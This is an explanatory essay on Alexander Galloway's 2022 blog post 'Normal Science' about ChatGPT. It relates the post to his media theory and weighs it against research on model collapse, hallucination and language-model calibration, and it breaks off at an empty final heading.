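# Alexander R. Galloway's blog essays on ChatGPT and large language models

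## Galloway's blog and the media theory behind it

Alexander R. Galloway (born 1974) is an American media theorist and computer programmer, and a professor of media, culture and communication at New York University. He earned a doctorate in literature from Duke University in 2001 and has written books on computer networks, video games, interfaces and the philosophy of the digital. He also posts short notes on media and theory on his blog. In "Normal Science", a note from December 2022, he argued that AI tools such as ChatGPT recycle the culture they learn from and cannot judge whether a statement is true. He predicted a decade or more of "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for research that solves problems inside an accepted framework without questioning it.

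Galloway builds software and theorises about it, according to *Alexander Galloway*, his NYU Steinhardt faculty profile. In Galloway and Woolbright's *Alexander Galloway with Andrew Woolbright* (2023), the two discuss his computer version of Kriegspiel, a strategy game that the French theorist Guy Debord designed in the 1970s. Galloway had written 49,000 lines of code for it and thought that maybe five or six people had played it. This programming work does not make him a specialist in machine learning. In Bode and Galloway's *#NOTALLDIGITALHUMANITIES* (2025), a May 2022 conversation with the literary scholar Katherine Bode, he calls himself an amateur programmer who thinks in variables, functions and screens full of symbols.

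"Normal Science" dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and Coventry University's *Galloway's three observations on AI saturation* (2022), a summary from 23 December, refers to the post as recent. The site non.copyriot has reposted the full text. Galloway was writing about ChatGPT, the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, and Copilot, a tool that writes code.

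*From Data to Information*, which Galloway posted some years before ChatGPT, doesn't mention AI but is relevant to it. He starts from the Latin root of "data", things having been given. He argues that anything given must already be something in particular, so it arrives with a form, and he agrees with the media historian Lisa Gitelman that no data are raw. If he is right, training data, the text or images from which a model learns, also have a form before training begins.

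### How a large language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The ship left the", for example, it might give "harbour" 30 per cent, "port" 25 per cent and "theorem" almost nothing. The program selects one token, often with some deliberate randomness so that it sometimes picks a less likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A long answer takes thousands of repetitions. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, which changes the probabilities. In training with human feedback, people compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This is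 a large part of why a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

Cao (2025) places the procedure in the older history of extrapolation, the statistical prediction of the next value in a series. The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the idea from missile science into communication engineering in 1941. Cao sees a chatbot's "hallucination", a fluent but false statement, as excessive extrapolation rather than a malfunction. Galloway spends much less time on the mechanism. He calls it a probabilistic distribution and turns directly to the consequences for culture and truth.

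Galloway brings twenty years of media theory to the subject, but the post cites none of his own books. It cites Kuhn, the philosopher Alain Badiou and the critic David Golumbia. Most connections between the post and his books are therefore a reader's inference, and some are much firmer than others.

### Control without prohibition

*Protocol* (2004) took its idea of control from a five-page essay by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Michel Foucault had described institutions that discipline people by confining and watching them. According to a review of Galloway's work in boundary 2 online, Deleuze thought that these enclosures (prisons, hospitals, factories, schools, the family) were breaking down and that a more fluid kind of power was replacing them. Galloway explains this to Woolbright using the example of a freeway. Drivers move fast and nobody locks them in, but they have to stop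 at the right times and keep under the speed limit, so they end up behaving much as the system requires.

In the 1990s enthusiasts described the internet as horizontal, chaotic and beyond anyone's control. Galloway tested this claim by studying protocols, the technical standards that underlie network communication. He found that the Internet Protocol, which gives each machine a numerical address, was unlike older infrastructure, but the Domain Name System, which matches those numbers to memorable names, looked much more hierarchical. He concluded that the new style of organisation managed people just as competently as the old one. By 2023 he thought the age of open protocols had mostly ended, sometime between 2005 and 2008, as activity moved onto company platforms. Galloway and Woolbright contrast email, which travels by a public standard, with direct messages that never leave one firm's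 system.

A chatbot partly fits this account. The user can type anything, and the developer has already used feedback training to shape which replies are likely, which is control in the freeway sense. But chatbots also refuse some requests outright, which is prohibition. Galloway makes neither point in "Normal Science".

His remarks to Woolbright about "smooth" space are closer to the post. The term comes from Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari, who contrasted striated space, layered like rock, with smooth space, which shifts like sand dunes or the sea. Galloway likes smooth space up to a point, but he says a wholly smooth space is white noise, "pure entropy", where meaning completely breaks down. He would rather stay a step or two back from it. Three months earlier he had also called AI entropic, comparing it to Alvin Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which Lucier plays a recording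 of his voice into a room and re-records it until only the room's hum remains.

In both remarks Galloway worries about systems that keep running after they have stopped meaning anything, but his remark to Woolbright was about Deleuze, not AI. The two noises are also close to physical opposites, since white noise spreads its energy over every frequency while Lucier's room concentrates it in a few. If entropy measures unpredictability, as it does in information theory, white noise has a lot of it and the hum has very little. In "Normal Science" Galloway seems to mean something more like depletion, where value leaves the system and less and less comes back.

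### Interfaces and ideology

Galloway's interest in interfaces, the subject of *The Interface Effect* (2012), came partly from irritation with people who talked about user-friendly design and wanted the interface to become invisible, whereas his own tradition tries to expose the apparatus. He also noticed that programmers use the word "interface" for something ordinary users never touch. He tells Bode that in the expression f(x), the parentheses are the interface to the function because they specify what it will accept. He calls this a control technology inside software, operating by the same logic as the freeway.

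This tradition treats ideology more as a surface that people take for granted, without seeing the conditions behind it, than as a set of false beliefs. Galloway's best example is counting the words in *Moby-Dick*, which he concedes may well teach you something new about the novel but will teach you nothing new about counting. He wants critics to read the number and also examine the device that produced it. He shows the same impatience at the start of *Big Bro*, his review of a book by the media theorist Wendy Chun, where he remembers snickering in 2008 when the editor Chris Anderson announced that data could now speak their truth without theory.

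*Flesh and Affect* (Appadurai, 2022), a review of Galloway's later book *Uncomputable*, discusses a related argument about black boxes. Marx described the commodity as a mystical shell around a rational core. Galloway reverses this for the computer, where the keyboard and screen look rational and the mystery is inside, in the network's nodes, codes and libraries.

This is the best-supported link to "Normal Science", because Galloway uses the same vocabulary in both places. In his exchange with Bode, he distinguishes manifest surfaces from latent operations, a distinction he credits to Chun. In the post, he calls AI "hyper-ideological" because it attends to the manifest material and disavows the latent conditions that make that material possible. Bode did not accept all of Galloway's case against counting, and replied that measurement helps to make the thing it measures, since *Moby-Dick*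 is a different object once someone has counted the word "whale" in it. One could argue that a model trained on a novel changes the novel in the same way.

### Digital, analog and uncomputable

Fazi, Galloway and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Theory*, define the digital as mediation that uses discrete units and the analog as mediation that uses continuous variation, without mentioning computers in either definition. In a 2011 catalogue essay, Galloway gave everyday examples. Fingers and the natural numbers are digital, while the arc of a bird in flight is analog. A reel of film is digital because its frames are separate, though each frame records continuous shades. The two modes also turn into each other. A wave looks purely analog until someone marks its peaks, or uses Fourier analysis to split it into simpler waves with measurable lengths.

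Galloway uses this distinction in "Normal Science", where he pairs Lucier's tape piece, which he labels analog, with a digital one in which the artist Cory Arcangel put a song through a compression algorithm 666 times. Both pieces degrade into mush, so discreteness alone does not explain what goes wrong with AI in that argument.

*Uncomputable* (2021) is about what lies beyond the limits of the digital. The word has a strict meaning in mathematics, where Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every formula of formal logic, whether it is provable. Galloway uses it far more widely. Appadurai lists lived experience, intuition, flesh and affect among the things it covers, and stresses that Galloway sees the computable and the uncomputable as having stimulated each other since the ancient Greeks. Galloway tells Bode that the mathematicians only caught up with what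 poets had known for centuries, but this obscures the difference between the two meanings. Turing's theorem concerns particular problems and applies equally to machines and to people following rules. It does not show that a machine cannot model taste or grief.

The book is better when it discusses specific cases, such as weaving, which Galloway connects to the computer through the loom. Another case is Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician who used John von Neumann's computer at Princeton in the 1950s to let numerical "genes" propagate and mutate. Galloway rewrote the procedure on a laptop and ran it. Every step is arithmetic, but the output resembles life, so Barricelli suits a book about the border.

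Appadurai thinks Galloway should instead contrast computation with calculation, because an algorithm is a recipe and has as little to do with numbers as cooking or weaving does. Finding the shortest route between two points is computation, while measuring its length is calculation. Appadurai also asks why computation now seems to be winning if it has always been in tension with its opposite. Galloway does not answer that in "Normal Science" either. He assumes that computation has won by supposing that AI already does all work of every kind.

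### What makes a symbolic order digital

In his own chapter of *Digital Theory*, Galloway tries to say exactly what a system needs in order to count as digital. He comes down to three relations:

- Digital identity, a/b. A thing is a ratio of two values of the same kind, as 4.5 is 9/2. Programmers know the "same kind" rule from data types: the machine compares an integer with an integer, and has to convert or check anything else first.
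- Digital difference, A = B. Two different things count as equal once symbols put quantities on them. His examples are 7 + 5 = 12 and Marx's 20 yards of linen = 1 coat.
- Digital judgment, A > B. For any two symbols there is some way to say which comes first or counts for more.

These rest on the principle A = A, which Galloway treats as older and broader than the digital. The principle has had opponents, including John Stuart Mill, who objected that one pound weight does not always weigh precisely the same as another. Galloway reads this as the analog philosopher's complaint that every name simplifies the thing it names.

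He adds that ranking is the only mechanism for judgment within digital systems. He does not apply this to chatbots, but it fits them closely. A model chooses a token by comparing probabilities, and developers collect human feedback by asking people which answer ranks higher. Neither comparison includes a separate measure of truth. This does not prove that a model cannot track the truth, because a ranking can do so if the people or tests behind it do.

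Galloway thinks there are ways out of the digital, unlike his co-author M. Beatrice Fazi, who treats it as the form of thought in general. One is the irrational number. No ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a unit square's diagonal, so digital notation can only name it, as √2. Another is analog proportion, a/b ≡ c/d. For example, a child's ears are to the child's head as the parent's ears are to the parent's head, and we see the likeness without counting anything.

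Language models make this second exit harder to keep separate. They represent tokens as long lists of numbers, and in some such systems the step from "man" to "woman" runs roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Galloway can accommodate this proportion expressed in digits, since he holds that the two modes constantly invert into each other, but it makes "discrete symbols" an incomplete description of what goes on inside a model.

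The third exit is dialectics, and here Galloway brings in AI himself. In Marx's formula M–C–M′, money buys commodities, including labour-power, and comes back as more money. Exchange between equals cannot explain the increase, but labour can, because it is a quality and not a number. Galloway applies this argument to meaning. He writes that Silicon Valley's answer to how data produce meaning is to calculate averages at great scale. (This is loose, since a model estimates what comes next given everything before it, which is how it can produce a sentence that nobody has written.) The answer he takes from Marx is that digital data can produce meaning only in a circuit with something nondigital.

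Applied to the 2022 post, the formula suggests why a system that uses its own output as input should deteriorate. People's writing, which Galloway regards as value that AI companies have stolen, comes out of somebody's work and life. When a model makes text from another model's text, number returns to number with no C in the middle. Galloway does not connect the two pieces in the chapter. His critics could also use the formula against him, because the circuit still runs through something nondigital as long as people write the prompts, rank the answers and throw out the bad ones.

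## The prediction that AI brings a long period of normal science

Kuhn set out the idea of normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, which means a body of theory, methods and model solutions from which they learn what to study and what an answer would look like. Normal science is the work of solving puzzles within that paradigm, such as measuring constants more precisely, extending the theory to new cases and clearing up inconsistencies. Kuhn didn't mean the term as an insult. Some results don't fit, and for a while researchers set these anomalies aside or patch the theory. If enough of them build up, the field may go into crisis and adopt a new paradigm, as astronomers did when they put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. After such a paradigm shift, people ask different questions, and some of the old ones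 stop making sense.

In Kuhn's account, normal science also produces the anomalies. An astronomer who has calculated a planet's position to a fraction of a degree can notice a small discrepancy that someone with a vague expectation would miss. Galloway does not consider that a machine that speeds up normal science might therefore bring the next revolution sooner.

His post begins with the humanities, where theorists had gone back to Marx and Hegel, literary scholars to formalism, and political theorists to classical models of power. Only Black studies and queer theory seemed to him to have any real energy. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal and gives more weight to AI. He suspects that AI is "a general condition for normal science", the opposite of the revolution that technology promoters were claiming.

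### From saturation to the room hum

Galloway argues through a thought experiment, categorical saturation, in which AI does all the work of a given kind. In this scenario, ChatGPT writes every undergraduate essay, every programmer generates code with Copilot, and every designer uses Stable Diffusion for storyboards and art direction.

Galloway thinks such a system would be centripetal, meaning that it would feed on its own output and keep pulling that output back within a fixed range. He compares this to positive feedback followed by normalisation. The feedback strengthens whatever is already common, and the normalisation keeps the result within that range. He also makes the economic claim that AI takes value out of the culture while "less and less is replenished", so each round has less to work with, and in the end little remains except the "room hum".

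The hum comes from Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room* (1969), in which he repeatedly re-records a voice explaining the procedure. The piece works because every room strengthens some frequencies relative to others. Suppose a room passes on 95 per cent of one frequency and 90 per cent of another. After 30 passes the first is about five times as strong as the second, and after 100 passes it is more than 200 times as strong. If someone turns the volume back up each time, the words dissolve into the tones at which the room resonates.

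Arcangel's piece does something similar to Iron Maiden's "The Number of the Beast", compressing it 666 times as a joke about the title. This kind of audio compression saves space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. One round does little harm, but the losses accumulate. Galloway writes that both works reveal a resonant frequency "while discarding less and less of the original signal". He seems to have meant *keeping* less and less, although the literal statement is also true towards the end, when hardly anything is left to discard.

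Galloway then becomes more hopeful. He expects AI's hum to give a precise picture of the infrastructure behind it, much as a listener can learn about a room's shape from its hum. He compares this to Kant's inquiry in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) into what makes knowledge possible. AI would in this way outline how people might overcome AI, though it could not recognise that outline. Galloway links this inability back to Kuhn, because people doing normal science also work within conditions they don't examine.

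A recent experiment did something close to Lucier's piece with AI models. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a text, a second model describe the picture, and the first draw the new description, for 100 rounds. They ran 700 of these loops from varied starting texts. All of them drifted to about a dozen stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, and other pairs of models gave similar results. These results support both parts of Galloway's analogy, because the loops lost their starting material and the scenes that remained revealed tendencies in the models that a single picture would not have.

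But nobody adds anything to these loops once they have started. Lucier doesn't speak again, and nobody in the experiment sees the repeated lighthouses and asks for a different image. Galloway's argument depends on how closely a culture full of AI resembles a loop with no new input.

### What happens when models learn from models

The room in Lucier's piece also stays the same, whereas AI companies keep building new models and train them partly on text that older models generated. Doing this repeatedly can cause a loss of variety and accuracy that researchers call model collapse. Most of their work on it came after Galloway's post.

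A bell curve is enough to show the effect. It has a mean, which fixes its centre, and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and measures the spread. Draw 100 samples from a bell curve and fit a new curve to them. Then throw the samples away, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the observed samples as probable as possible, measures the spread around the samples' own average. The samples always lie at least as close to their own average as to the true mean (in total squared distance), so the estimate tends to come out too small. For n samples it is too small on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derive again for their own version of the problem. With 100 samples the factor is 0.99, and every round applies it again:

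expected variance after t rounds = 0.99^t × original variance

After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the variance is left.

Correcting the bias keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in each run still goes to zero. Coin flips show how this can happen. If a number is multiplied by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, the average factor is 1, yet one head and one tail multiply the number by 0.75. Over many flips, a few lucky runs grow enormous and keep the average constant, while nearly all the others shrink. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 runs with 100 samples a round. The spread shrank towards zero in every run, and the means settled at different values.

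The scattered means are a problem for Galloway's hopeful argument. Lucier's room produces roughly the same hum every time, but the bell curve settles in a different place in each run, mostly by chance. Real models also have systematic biases, which would leave a more informative residue.

The collapse can also be very slow. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds of the maximum-likelihood fit remove only about 0.01 per cent of the variance. Suresh and colleagues also calculated how long a model that simply counts words would take to lose one. By their bound, a word that occurs 1,000 times in the original text has more than a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds. For a word that occurs once, the bound guarantees only about a 1 per cent chance.

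Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated this for several generations. By the fifth, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

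In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that new data normally join the old data instead of replacing them. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose each round when they replaced the previous data with the latest model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment measures drift from a starting point that was already synthetic. They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch in round i is only 1/i of the pool, and the error it adds shrinks like 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes about 1.65, whereas with replacement each round adds a full 1, so the total keeps growing.

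Their image models did less well. Models trained on photographs of faces still produced men and women after several rounds of accumulation, but they seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, and his colleagues conclude that the worst scenarios are readily avoidable but that the loss of rare material is a serious threat. For Galloway, this form of collapse matters most,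 because a new paradigm begins as something that hardly anybody believes.

Other researchers are gloomier. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, hold that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays the decline, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt improvement. Stagnation is much less severe than collapse, though it is arguably closer to what Galloway predicted. So far, models have kept improving dramatically while synthetic text has spread.

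Turgeman and Tirer's work bears most directly on Galloway's phrase "less and less is replenished". In their setup, each new batch is an unlabelled mix of fresh real samples and the model's own, and all the old data stay in the pool. Whether the model converges on the truth depends on the real share of each new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the pool. If the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit, the model converges, and otherwise it doesn't. With equal batches, a steady 1 per cent of real data gives a sum of roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows slowly but without limit. If the real share instead falls like 1/t in round t, the sum behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and stays finite. So the model can still converge on a dwindling supply of new human material, provided the supply doesn't dwindle too fast. Even if it does, the damage is limited. When training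 starts from 100 real samples and all data are kept, the expected variance never drops below 98 per cent of its true value.

Once more than half of each new batch is synthetic, however, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly than it could, and convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100 per cent. Eventual convergence is little comfort to people who have to live through the intervening rounds.

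The real web is not yet saturated with AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and at that pace it would reach half around the end of 2029. It was 11.6 per cent on the web's most central sites and 27.5 per cent on the least connected ones. These figures include both old and new pages, so the share among new pages may well be higher.

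Galloway's defenders could answer that he was writing about culture, which can repeat itself without any model being retrained. People read machine-written text, pick up its habits and write more of the same. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this open social loop from the closed technical one, and notes that people or institutions select what persists in the social loop. That seems right, but it weakens the comparison with Lucier, because those who select can let new things in. The kind of selector also matters. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), which is about models that learn from their own programs, distinguishes between compiling or running the code, which tracks correctness, and having a model review its own work, which does not.

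### Solved problems and new questions

Galloway expected normal science to last "a decade or more", so until at least the end of 2032. He did not say what would count as an early end to it. The best candidates so far come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a proof checker can provide an outside test.

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This seems to count against the centripetal claim, because a system that could only pull everything back towards existing opinion would presumably have arrived at 2.

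A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions. The proof came from an internal Anthropic model, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM hypothesis held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps. The APSP hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes essentially n³ steps. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. This makes almost no practical difference. For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring fixed overhead. The theoretical effect is larger, because researchers had relied on both hypotheses, showing that many other problems must be hard if these two are.

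Still, a Kuhnian could fairly reply that all of these problems were what Kuhn called puzzles. People had posed them in advance, in terms any specialist would accept, and everyone knew what a solution would look like. Even the refuted hypotheses may need only slightly smaller exponents, and normal scientists make that kind of correction all the time.

Some leading mathematicians make a similar distinction without mentioning Kuhn. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, Terence Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) similarly defends an earlier declaration on the ground that mathematics exists mainly to expand what people understand. These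 arguments don't show that AI prevents new understanding, since a surprising proof can lead to a new theory if people study it.

The Kuhnian reply also weakens Galloway's prediction. If solving a famous problem counts as normal science whenever someone had already posed it, then most of the great human proofs were normal science too. On Kuhn's account, nearly every field is in a normal period nearly all the time, so anyone who predicts ten years of it will usually be right, with or without AI. The prediction is interesting only if it means that AI will make the period longer than it would otherwise have been. An essay published by Triple Ampersand (2025) avoids this difficulty by making a smaller claim. It applies Kuhn's term to the language models themselves and treats their successive versions as incremental growth without a change in kind.

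Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a test that would be harder to explain away. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported the proposal in *'It's Soon'*. Success would be strong evidence against Galloway, since general relativity replaced the framework within which physicists had studied gravity. Failure would be weaker evidence for him, because he writes about a whole culture that uses AI, and a physicist working with a model might manage what the model could not do alone. The examiners would also know the answer, whereas in a real revolution people have to recognise a good idea that looks wrong by the standards they were taught.

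### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

AI could also prolong normal science in a more ordinary way, by drawing researchers towards the same well-studied problems. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI methods, and checked its choices against expert labels. A second model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its furthest point.

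The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground than the others by this measure, and papers citing the same AI work were 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so individuals have a strong incentive to use it even though it may narrow the field. The availability of data best explained the concentration, as AI research gathers where data are plentiful.

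This is probably the best quantitative evidence for Galloway's prediction, but it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The 4.63 per cent is the difference between AI papers and other papers, not the amount by which science as a whole narrowed, and AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total. The distance measure depends on the single most remote paper in a batch, although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also indicated concentration. Most of the period studied predates large language models. Hao and colleagues also leave out mathematics and computer science, and they say that they cannot fully establish causation.

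Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the other direction after a single release. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had one. Drug developers have not shifted toward these proteins so far. The two findings are compatible if AI research goes where the data are, because a tool that supplies data about neglected proteins can then lead people to study them.

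## Whether a language model's output can be true, false or meaningful

One of Galloway's reasons for expecting normal science is that AI cannot judge truth, and he makes two arguments for this. The first, fractal failure, is that AI's outputs are never true, even when they look right. The second, absolute failure, is that nothing in a model can distinguish a right output from a wrong one. Galloway conflates the two. When he introduces the second, he says he has already written that AI doesn't know when it's wrong, but he hadn't in the text that non.copyriot reposted. A thermometer can give a correct reading without being able to check it, so absolute failure might hold even if fractal failure doesn't.

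### Fractal failure

Galloway's argument for fractal failure seems to be that a model's output is a sample from a probability distribution, and such a sample can be likely or unlikely but not true. On this view, a correct answer is no more true than an incorrect one, and this holds "at all levels of scale". Galloway doesn't list the levels, but the obvious ones are a word, a sentence and a whole essay. He calls AI's successes "probabilistic scatter charts of truth conditions", and he admits that if "true" doesn't apply to them, "false" and "failure" don't quite apply either.

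That admission is a problem for his argument about absolute failure. If no output can be false, a model has no errors to miss, but absolute failure requires some outputs to be wrong.

The second step also looks mistaken. Whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true depends on what the words mean in English and on which city is Australia's capital, so the sentence would still be true if someone had picked the words at random.

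Galloway's point is easier to defend if it is about assertion. Someone who asserts a thing becomes answerable for it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, calls this a public commitment. In her example, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining. If the friend says yes, they are committed to the claim about rain, but can still deny having given any advice about the umbrella. The blogger deontologistics, in *Computation and its Connotations*, uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red!" at red things. The parrot isn't asserting anything, because it doesn't understand what follows from something being red, such as that it is coloured and isn't green. People can still rely on the squawk and assert for themselves that the thing is red.

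Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can also produce the inferences, but it is much less clear that it can be answerable for them. A reader who finds a mistake in an encyclopaedia can complain to the editors, whose reputation suffers if they ignore it. A chatbot's apology commits nobody to anything unless the company behind it accepts responsibility. So a model's sentences can be true, but perhaps only a person or an institution can assert them. This is a reasonable worry about relying on AI, but a much smaller claim than Galloway's.

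### Absolute failure and the five fingers

"Absolute failure" also starts from the fact that the model is a probability distribution. Galloway infers that no part of it could "confirm or deny the truth of a statement", so it can't detect its own errors. He also argues that pointing out the errors to the model won't fix them. If Stable Diffusion draws a beautiful portrait of someone with eight fingers on each hand, he writes, you can't "tell" the network that hands typically have five. The one exception he allows is a human editor who changes the input data and retrains the model.

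Galloway's use of the word "typically" weakens his argument, because a distribution over pictures can represent what hands are typically like. A model that draws eight fingers on a hand has learned that distribution badly, and a better model can draw five without anyone specifying the number.

Users can now also tell a chatbot about its errors. Someone who complains about an extra finger can often get a corrected picture, because the complaint becomes part of the input and changes what is likely to come next. The complaint doesn't change the model itself, so the next user to ask for a portrait starts with the same model. Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University and one of Galloway's co-authors on *Digital Theory*, explained in an interview with Robin Manley that models don't train during conversations, so a user is always querying a slice of past language. Telling a chatbot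 about an error therefore does have an effect, contrary to Galloway's claim, though he was right that the underlying error remains.

Galloway's exception is a bigger problem for his argument. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of its answers before he wrote the post, so he was describing a product of the process he exempts. If retraining can correct errors, the failure is limited to a model that nobody is maintaining, and so isn't absolute.

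### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

It also doesn't follow that a probability distribution can't be used to judge truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn one into a judge. They take a statement, look up the probability that the model assigns to it, and classify the statement as valid if the probability is above a threshold. They test this on a mixture of half valid statements and half random but plausible errors, and prove that, roughly,

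share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

This leaves out two correction terms. They are small if plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues used the inequality to explain why models make mistakes, but it also works in the other direction. If errors make up 10 per cent of a model's output, it can misclassify at most about 5 per cent of the test statements. So a calibrated model that rarely produces falsehoods also contains a fairly good test for them.

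Galloway could fairly reply that this truth is second-hand, because the proof assumes that everything in the training data is valid, which means people have already checked it. The model also has little to learn from where the data are thin. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

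Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth making. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9.

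Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models ran from 4 to 59 per cent. A low rate doesn't prove much on its own, since a model that declined every question would score zero. But the spread is hard to reconcile with a single failure built into the whole technology.

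Researchers have also asked models to state how confident they are. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model's score was the average squared gap between its stated probability of being right and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options with 25 per cent confidence each time would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), and five models did worse than random guessing. The score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone.

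Language models are overconfident on average. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the most overconfidence on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, 72 per cent of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of about 80 per cent or more. No model declined to answer, though the audit gave no credit for declining.

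*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) may report the most revealing result. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, mostly regardless of whether it was right. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer and as high as 60 per cent when the model did. So the model had the information needed to reject those answers but failed to use it when the answers appeared as its own. This serious defect differs from the one Galloway describes.

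Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a similar mixture in research mathematics. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was defective. For the other 87, the average forecast was 62 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. The forecasts did partly separate successes from failures, since a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71 per cent of the time. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75 per cent, compared with five of the remaining 70.

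### A test from outside the model

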